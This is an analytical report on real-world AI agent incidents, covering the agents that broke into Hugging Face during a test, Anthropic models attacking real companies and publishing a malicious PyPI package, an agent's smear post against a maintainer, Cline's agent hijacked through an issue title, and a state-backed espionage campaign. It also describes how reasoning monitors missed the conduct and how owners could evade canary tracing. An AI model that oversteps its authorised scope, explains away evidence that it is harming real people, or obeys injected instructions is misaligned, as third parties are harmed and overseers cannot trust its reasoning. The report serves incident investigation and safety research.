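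The final set of transcripts seems nearly complete for its period. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to a likely author. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact the report, and it let the investigators quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

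Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, Sol's summary didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but can't rule them out.

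The rough counts are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted, which depend more on Sol's judgment. OpenAI could have had a second model from another developer check a sample. It could have done this without sending any transcripts outside the company by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did to analyse its own logs.

The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about agents. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them. The public account of the June advice is therefore a sentence or two from OpenAI, which gave the advice and doesn't explain who was consulted or what they thought the agents were doing.

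OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is also questionable. According to its own records, agents got onto the internet in May and took over the package server in June, so a third breach in July was hardly unexpected.

### One cause or several

Most public descriptions of the incident attributed it to one cause. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites an ABC7 report that OpenAI's technology "acted on its own". It also quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who compared OpenAI's announcement to a press release by someone who had committed "felony computer hacking". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave an account closer to the evidence. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened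 autonomously".

The agents were OpenAI's instruments while they attacked their assigned programs and actors when they attacked Hugging Face, because no person had chosen that target or approved the break-in. Calling them actors doesn't make any of the human decisions irrelevant. Dividing the causation into, say, 60% for the agents and 40% for OpenAI doesn't help, because if the intrusion needed both a test with the filters off and agents that would go outside it, removing either would have prevented the intrusion entirely. Percentages might be a way to divide blame or costs, but those questions are separate from causation, as is OpenAI's legal exposure.

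Labeling a problem by one cause can also lead people to fix only that cause. In early July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a security fault in a server. It repaired the server and gave the agents the same test again, including the tasks they couldn't solve.

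## Establishing what the model knew and aimed at

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, which gave investigators something close to an admission. Other models have written that their targets were fake. Whether such a model is an instrument or an actor depends on how it understood its situation. Suppose a tester orders an attack on a simulated network, but a configuration error connects the model to the real internet. If the model has good reason to believe that strangers' systems are part of the exercise, it is carrying out the tester's order, and the tester's error made that order harmful. If it has good reason to think that the systems belong to strangers and attacks them anyway, the model itself has chosen a harmful means.

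### Four intrusions and a changed verdict

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report of 30 July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three intrusions into real systems. All three happened in *capture-the-flag* exercises built by the testing company Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompts told the models, wrongly, that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could search.

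- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its simulated target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the invented one. It attacked that company in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the invented company regularly installed a software package that didn't yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in under an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
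- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target on the internet and broke into a stranger's system.

Anthropic judged these incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. None of the models had to break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

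Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment attributes the conduct to *biased reasoning*, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and to *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic also regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written.

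By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine. A search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats these incidents as a problem with how the tests were supplied, rather than as four model failures, because the same partner built all four exercises. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they responded so differently to what they found there.

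Anthropic was judging its own models, often with other Claude models as graders, so an outside check matters. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is broader access than OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigation's first term is eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Two later METR publications cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about the speed of research.

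### Reading the chain of thought

An inquiry into what a model knew naturally starts with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before and between its actions. On this evidence alone, Mythos 5 looks sincerely mistaken. According to Anthropic, it described 72% of what its tools returned as part of a simulation, did not address whether another 27% was real, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Opus 4.7, by contrast, counted 433 users in the company's database, called them real, and kept looking for the flag among them.

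To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool output in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In context, the research model did better than Mythos 5 but was still biased. While debating whether its surroundings were real, it read 31% of the evidence as suggesting they were, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

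These gaps probably overstate the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. A careful person who had read it would at first doubt that the systems were real. Suppose this person initially puts the chance that they are real at 1%, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the pieces are independent, one raises the chance to about 3%, five to 71%, and ten to 99.8%. They are not really independent, since a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. But few testers would build a replica with working payment pages for a single exercise, and Mythos 5 saw far more than ten pieces of evidence.

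A model doesn't write out everything that affects its choices, and what it does write can mislead a reader. Anthropic tested a model-based monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. Anthropic's own staff had been misled in much the same way in July.

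### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though most of the evidence in the meantime had suggested that its actions might affect real systems.

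The answers also varied with the supposed audience. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 usually answered that the company was real (89%) and that it had authorisation to enter the system (75%). Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live systems. Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no such permission. But this was a leading question, in which Anthropic also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission. The concession is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.7 could work out that it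 lacked permission, but weak evidence that it knew this during the attack. The same caution applies to the research model, which at least partly admitted its bias in every answer after Anthropic had described the bias to it.

Järviniemi and colleagues used similar questions to study Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer during AISI's tests. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the testers had planted the maintainer, although ordinary programmers often keep such files. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

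The wording of the question also affected these results. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

### Rerunning the model with changed evidence

The third method is to rerun the model from a point in the transcript with different evidence and count how often it does the same thing. If the model was acting on a belief, evidence against that belief should change what it does.

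The table shows how often each model continued in Anthropic's reruns. What counts as continuing differs between models, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued before the change | Continued after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
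| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | A fictional company's name in place of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A statement, placed in its reasoning, that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The added signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. It gave up its route to PyPI only when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an imitation. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

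A plain statement does not always stop an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 resumed its attack on the maintainer. With 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model continued the attack in every sample. They then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a rough 95% interval of 4% to 30%).

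The position of a warning seems to matter as much as its wording. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own work followed it.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended instead on whether it appeared to have permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real and assumed it had arranged to take part. Signs that the model lacked permission changed its behavior a lot, and most of what it still did after the notice was harmless reading.

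The research model probably stopped its attack so promptly by luck, which undermines Anthropic's tentative suggestion in the July report that more advanced models behave better. The model had stopped after recognising a real company's name, but in reruns from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every later stretch of ten actions gave the same independent chance, it would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if its choices were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

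The research model would probably have stopped much earlier if it had been given a way to. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model did so within four turns of losing its target in every rerun.

Reruns also have flaws. They start in the middle of an attack, so a model may continue partly because it has already begun. The inserted evidence may look odd, and another model has to invent the results of any further actions. Comparing rates between versions of a transcript is more reliable than using the rate for one version, because most of these flaws affect both. Anthropic trusts the reruns less than the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. But the reruns seem to be better evidence of what a model was responding to, since they don't rely on its account of itself.

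### Examining internal activations

Anthropic used two tools to read a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. A template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

The lens and the autoencoder both gave slight hints that Mythos 5 was less sure than its writing suggested. Where it described its environment as simulated, the lens picked up words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of 234 actions (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the system was real while the model was calling it a simulation. The autoencoder also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" fairly consistently for 4% of the answers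 in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless.

This is weak evidence of concealed knowledge. Autoencoders sometimes produce fabricated output, and a model writing out reasons to continue is literally building a justification. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

### How often the conduct recurs

A few transcripts can't show how common the conduct is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model committed at least one severely harmful act, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1.

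The newer models therefore improve on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company four times, scored only 22% in the same exercise. The rates also depend heavily on how the test is designed. Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code in the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote. Anthropic, however, counted a wider range of acts, made the permitted route impossible, and used a simulator that tried to provoke misconduct.

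In every harmful run, the model had also treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to take the whole environment for a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. The exercise was in fact simulated, but the model had earlier reasoned the same way on the real internet and been wrong.

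Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it did find a decision that it now calls a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was given some impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure on them. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and its results in alignment tests were only slightly worse. A later experiment found less biased reasoning in a version trained with more of the impossible tasks. Treating the incident as misalignment led Anthropic to examine this human decision, which it might never have done if it had kept to the July verdict and repaired only the test environment.

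### Belief, intention and recklessness as patterns of conduct

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The reruns suggest working definitions that depend only on how conduct changes with the evidence. (Criminal law has its own tests of intent.)

A model *believes* something if it acts and answers as though it were true in a range of situations, and if contrary evidence changes both its actions and its answers. To check whether a belief explains an attack, an investigator can calculate

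$$\Delta = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{original evidence}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{evidence against the belief}).$$

For Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission, $\Delta$ was 46 percentage points with the notice and 69 with the operator's note. For Mythos 5's supposed belief that it was in a simulation, $\Delta$ was about zero until the evidence became unambiguous. So the belief in permission explains Opus 4.7's conduct much better than the supposed belief in a simulation explains Mythos 5's.

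A model *intends* a result if it keeps changing its methods to bring that result about and drops any method that no longer serves it. Mythos 5 clearly intended to publish the package. Over more than 1,300 actions, it tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It doesn't seem to have intended harm to strangers, since in some reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish once it knew that the host was real. When the research model was given a way to quit, it quit as readily as it attacked.

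A model is *reckless* if it registers a serious risk to others, does not aim at the harm, and continues about as often when the evidence of risk is stronger. Mythos 5 fits this closely, because the added evidence changed what it wrote but not its conduct. This definition is narrower than Anthropic's, which also covers models that hardly considered the risk. The early Opus 4.6 looks more careless than reckless, because it never questioned its authorisation and raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning.

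By these definitions, Mythos 5 was an actor when it published the package, although nobody had told it which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. The testers had given their invented company a name very close to a real one and set no limits on the search, so they partly caused its assumption that it had permission. But it knew that the users were real and almost never asked whether anyone had agreed to the attack. It seems fair to call it an actor too, though people contributed more to the outcome in its case.

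### Whether the words are only metaphors

A sceptic could object that "belief" and "recklessness" are metaphors borrowed from human psychology. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and the text that fits a capture-the-flag prompt is the sort a determined hacker would write. On this view, the model's statement "this is a simulation" is only a plausible next line.

The best reply is that, unlike a figure of speech, a claim about what a model believed can be tested by changing the prompt. Someone who thinks that Opus 4.7 believed it had permission will expect a notice prohibiting access to deter it, and further proof that the company is real to make no difference. Both predictions were correct. Someone who accepts the July account of Mythos 5 will expect strong signs that the situation is real to stop it, but they didn't.

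This reply justifies mental vocabulary only where the predictions hold. Mythos 5's answers about real-world harm fell steeply as it worked, then jumped back to about 40% after a summary replaced its working record, so it may not have held any single belief throughout. A description without mental vocabulary, that the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing, predicts how quickly reminders of scope wear off. A successful prediction also does not show that a model is conscious or deserves blame, since one can predict a chess program's moves quite well by saying that it intends to win.

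The predictions are still useful for preventing the next incident. A tester who uses Opus 4.7 can prevent most such attacks by stating in the prompt which systems are off limits. With Mythos 5, the tester would have to repeat the instruction throughout the task and would still need to disconnect the internet.

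## Sorting harms that people and agents bring about together

Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 with changed evidence because it had the models, the prompts and the full transcripts. After an incident in ordinary use, a single party rarely has all three. The agent's owner may have kept no records, the model's developer may have seen only part of the job, and the victim sees only what the agent did. Investigators still have to find out who set the goal, who chose the means and who could have stopped the harm. With agents, each of these roles can pass from a person to a model partway through the job.

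### Four ways the line blurs

When a person gives an agent a *broad goal*, the agent chooses how to pursue it. Someone who tells an agent to fix bugs in other people's software leaves it to decide whom to approach and what to do if they refuse. The person can realistically intervene only if the agent shows its plan before acting. A harmless assignment doesn't excuse the agent's choice of means, and CSIS counts harmful action that advances an assigned objective as more concerning than an ordinary error. To prove that the agent chose the means, an investigator needs its plan and every instruction in force when it started, including those in standing files. The agent chose the harmful step if that step first appears in the plan and nothing a person wrote called for it.

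Work can also pass through *several agents*. A lead agent divides the job and hands out the parts, so it chooses some of the means, and the agents below it may never see the goal. Suppose a manager asks for a supplier's price list, meaning that somebody should request it. The lead agent tells another agent to retrieve the list from the supplier's server, and that agent guesses a password. Each instruction resembles the one before it, yet no person ordered a break-in. The manager also had little chance to intervene, because the decisive message went from one agent to another. Proving this would require a log that links each message between agents to whatever prompted it, back to a person. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' message board gave investigators much of this record.

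In a *prompt injection*, an outsider sets the goal and supplies most of the means, and the model has little part except the last chance to refuse. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks on agents. Investigators need the exact text the agent read just before its conduct changed, with the source and the time, because a hijacked agent looks the same as one that overreached if the log holds only the agent's commands.

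Finally, a person may *leave an agent running* and stop checking on it. The owner can still intervene but no longer does, while the agent keeps choosing new means to the goal. If the agent can edit its own standing instructions, it may also come to set part of the goal. An investigator would want the agent's reports to its owner, the times the owner read them, the owner's replies, and a dated history of every file the agent could change. An owner who received no warning is in a very different position from one who read a warning and did not act on it.

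### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and breached a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

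Anthropic's full report describes how the time was divided in two typical operations. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing the attack code and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. These figures put the human share of the combined time at about 1% to 14%.

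That share is weak evidence of who chose the harm. The operators picked the targets and built the framework that ran the attacks. They also approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final theft. A director who approves a plan in five minutes has still decided on it, even if the staff took a month to write it. Claude decided which databases looked valuable and which passwords to try, but only as ways to carry out a break-in that people had ordered. It was therefore an instrument, as in the case of the ordered break-in. It would have become an actor if it had attacked an organisation that the operators had not chosen, but Anthropic describes no such attack.

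The operators also exploited the division of work among agents. Their framework split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate alone, such as checking a credential or scanning a network. They told Claude that it was working for a real cybersecurity firm on a defensive test. A model that sees only one innocent-looking task has little chance to refuse the whole attack, so the operators held the overall goal themselves and deliberately removed the model's opportunity to object to it.

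The 80–90% figure is uncertain. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and it inferred the model's independence partly from the speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second. It couldn't observe how long people spent building the framework or using the stolen material. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so the operators had to check its results, and some of that checking probably happened where Anthropic couldn't see it. The estimate may therefore understate the human share. The classification doesn't depend on the figure, because the approvals would make Claude an instrument whether it did 80% or 99% of the work.

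Other investigators may have less evidence than Anthropic did. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal-data breach by an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). A regulator investigating such a case from the victim's side starts without the operators' instructions, which were Anthropic's best evidence.

### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

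In February 2026, an agent running under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had set that task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

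The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the owner's account. The owner called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with its own accounts. Its instructions were to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. When it reported a comment, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies commissioning the post or reading it before publication, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the owner replied, "you should act more professional". The owner has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

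If this account is true, the agent was an actor, because it chose a harmful way to pursue a harmless goal. But the agent had been reporting back, and the owner explicitly gave up the chance to intervene by telling it to stop asking.

The agent's personality file complicates the question of who set the goal. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and shouldn't stand down when it is right. It also has a rule against being an asshole, so the attack followed several of the file's lines and broke another. OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite this file, and the owner doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the misspelled lines and the agent wrote some of the smoother ones. A dated history of the file would have shown who wrote each line.

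Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without the owner directing or approving it, 20% that the owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. The owner's writing also differs from the agent's, even in the shape of the apostrophes.

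This is good evidence that a machine wrote the post but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. A one-line order such as "write a post about him" would have left the same traces on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The choice between 75% and 20% therefore rests largely on the owner's word and on guesses about motive. In the owner's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. But the owner is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours, and has released no log of their exchanges. The companies that supplied the models might have had parts of that log, but the owner had switched between several so that none would have the full picture.

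### Cline's hijacked agent

Cline makes an open-source coding tool. On 21 December 2025, it set up an agent running on Claude to sort the bug reports and other requests on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and the agent could run commands on the machine it worked on. An outsider could therefore give the agent orders by writing them in the title of a report. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

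Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness and reported it to Cline on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists four further attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company then tried to cancel the credentials that an attacker might have stolen, but deleted the wrong one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. When Khan passed this on, Cline replied that none of the old ones still worked.

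On 17 February somebody used the surviving credential to publish a false version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the harness that MJ Rathbun ran on. There were about 4,000 downloads, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no stolen user data, so the damage was small, but the same route could have delivered something much worse.

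The outsider set the goal and chose the means, so the agent was the outsider's instrument. For weeks, Cline had the best chance to intervene. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's release process from 31 January. If these were traces of the theft, Cline could have prevented it by removing the agent at any time in the 30 days after Khan's first report. In that case, Khan's publication would also not be to blame for the theft, since it came nine days later. Anthropic, as the model's developer, had some responsibility for how readily Claude followed a stranger's instructions. When Khan tested a planted instruction on a copy of Cline's setup, Claude followed it every time.

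The entry route is the weak point in this reconstruction. Khan said it was unclear whether the intruder got in through the agent, though he thought that was the most obvious path. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a single report on GitHub with instructions hidden in its title. An outsider could find the planted text because it was on a public page. If it had arrived in a private email that the agent's log didn't keep, Cline might have found commands with no apparent source.

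The AI Incident Database sensibly records several roles in the case. Its entry, *Incident 1680*, lists Anthropic among the developers, Cline and the unknown attackers among the deployers, and Cline again among those harmed. If only one label were allowed, the case would have to be filed under either "misuse", which leaves out Cline's negligence, or "misalignment", which leaves out the attackers.

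### Whether to drop the distinction

Richard Ngo would stop sorting such cases into misuse and misalignment. He offered this argument as a provocation in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, that drew on his earlier research at OpenAI. People now use AI as a tool, he argues, but once AIs are agents, misuse will mostly consist of telling one to do something autonomously. What follows will look much the same as when an AI starts by itself. Only "the very first bit" will differ, and he doubts that this difference should be the main way to divide threats.

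His technical argument is that the two problems require much of the same work. A developer needs many of the same tools to monitor models for bad conduct as it does to monitor customers. A model that secretly waits for the right moment to change its behaviour resembles a model with a planted backdoor. Hidden messages that one AI uses to corrupt another resemble jailbreaks, except that a person usually writes the jailbreak.

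Ngo thinks that which group is involved matters more for policy than whether a person or an AI leads it. Releasing open models looks dangerous if the worry is terrorists making bioweapons, but if the worry is states, they will have the AI anyway, and open models may help everyone else defend themselves. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is also a very different threat from one running throughout a major military. He proposes the term *misaligned coalition* for a group of people and AIs trying to "grab power in illegitimate ways". Terrorist groups and lawbreaking corporations would both count, and outsiders mostly wouldn't need to know who was in charge.

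The espionage campaign partly supports his view. Anthropic caught it because the attack was sustained, which would have looked suspicious whoever had started it. A company under attack can also shut out an intruder without knowing whether a person is directing it. For detection and emergency response, it seems reasonable to treat the coalition as a single unit.

The trouble comes when somebody has to prevent a repeat, because screening users doesn't fix a model that overreaches. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts, which at least cut off people who wanted break-ins. A check on MJ Rathbun's owner would probably have found a hobbyist who wanted some bugs fixed, and banning that hobbyist would do nothing about the next agent with a similar personality file. A harness rule requiring a person to approve any post about a named individual might have prevented that attack, but it wouldn't have stopped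 the spies, who willingly gave approval. Cline needed a different fix. It removed the agent and decided that any replacement would be able to read but not run commands.

The definition of a coalition also leaves out many of the awkward cases. Neither MJ Rathbun nor its owner seems to have been seeking power, and the same goes for the money-making agent and its user. Ngo's term suits the large, organised threats that interest him better than it suits overreach on an ordinary job.

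The "very first bit" is often the easiest part to check, since it is an instruction that somebody typed. Ngo is right that an incident can involve both bad people and a bad model, and Grace concludes much the same about Bob, her businessman. That is a reason to apply both remedies, which one can't do without telling the two problems apart.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

These distinctions have little practical use if nobody can find the agent's owner. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" before MJ Rathbun's owner came forward, and he still has only an anonymous account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why this is so common. The victim can see what the agent does but not which model it uses or who pays for it. The company that hosts the model has logs linked to a customer's account, but can't tell which of its many simultaneous sessions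 is causing trouble elsewhere. Hugging Face was in the victim's position in July. Investigators can combine such records case by case, but Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

They propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the marker and notes when the agent reads it. It then asks the companies that host models to search their logs for the marker within a few moments of that time. Each company runs the search internally and returns a ranked list of matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the account, or give the account's details to investigators under legal process.

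If the owner isn't trying to hide, the marker can be a made-up reference number. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a hacking exercise, whenever the text reached the model. On web pages, software that strips or summarises text removed some markers, but the most durable visible ones got through more than 60% of the time.

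An owner who wants to hide can have another program rewrite everything before the model sees it, which destroys a reference number. For such owners, the marker is a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, a topic and a habit of speech. The authority secretly picks $k$ properties from a longer list, and the company reports a match if a session contains at least $m$ of them. Picking five from 30, as in the test on conversations, gives 142,506 possible combinations, so an owner who knows the list still can't tell which properties to remove.

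The table gives results for five planted properties. The company needed to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other settings. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the owner knows the full list and rewrites every listed property that turns up.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
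| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing hardly helps the owner, but targeted rewriting works very well in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. In a separate test with nine planted properties, however, targeted rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and the company still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. An owner could instead discard every session that contained enough properties from the list. At the stricter settings Chocron and colleagues chose for this test, that meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations, which would leave a scammer with little income. It also meant discarding 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary hacking sessions.

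The wrong matches look like the bigger problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 conversations are active when the agent reads the marker. At a wrong-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 innocent sessions will match along with the right one. A stricter setting in the study cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. So a match is a reason to look at an account, but nowhere near enough to accuse its holder.

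Repeating the exercise should greatly reduce false matches. If the authority planted a fresh marker three times and the errors were independent, the expected number of innocent accounts matching every time would fall from 150 to about 0.03, while the right account would match all three times in about 90% of cases. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a complaints line with many angry callers would keep matching "angry caller". The agent would also have to stay active long enough to read all three markers.

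The experiments did not closely resemble real use. Another model wrote the conversations, and the hacking agent ran on a small model in 15 purpose-built exercises. The rate of wrong matches for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the markers easier to find. The method can't work on an agent whose owner runs the model on private machines, and careful criminals may move to such models if tracing becomes routine.

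But it might well have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent read replies on GitHub and stayed active for six days after the attack, so GitHub could have put a reference number in a reply and asked each of the main model companies to search for it. A match would have led to an account, and its log would probably have held some of the owner's messages to the agent, since these also went through the models. Shambaugh would then have had evidence, rather than just odds, about whether anyone ordered the post.

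When an agent has been hijacked, the search leads to the wrong person first. If investigators had planted a marker for the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, they would have found Cline's own account. They would then have had to read further in the log to find the bug report title containing the instructions that hijacked the agent, and ask GitHub who wrote it.

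## Choosing whom to hold liable in civil law

To recover its losses in civil law, a firm that has traced an agent to its owner must still choose defendants and a legal theory for each, prove causation, answer the defences and argue over how to divide the damages. Some theories treat the model as an instrument that people made or used badly, while others treat it as an actor whose wrongs somebody else must pay for.

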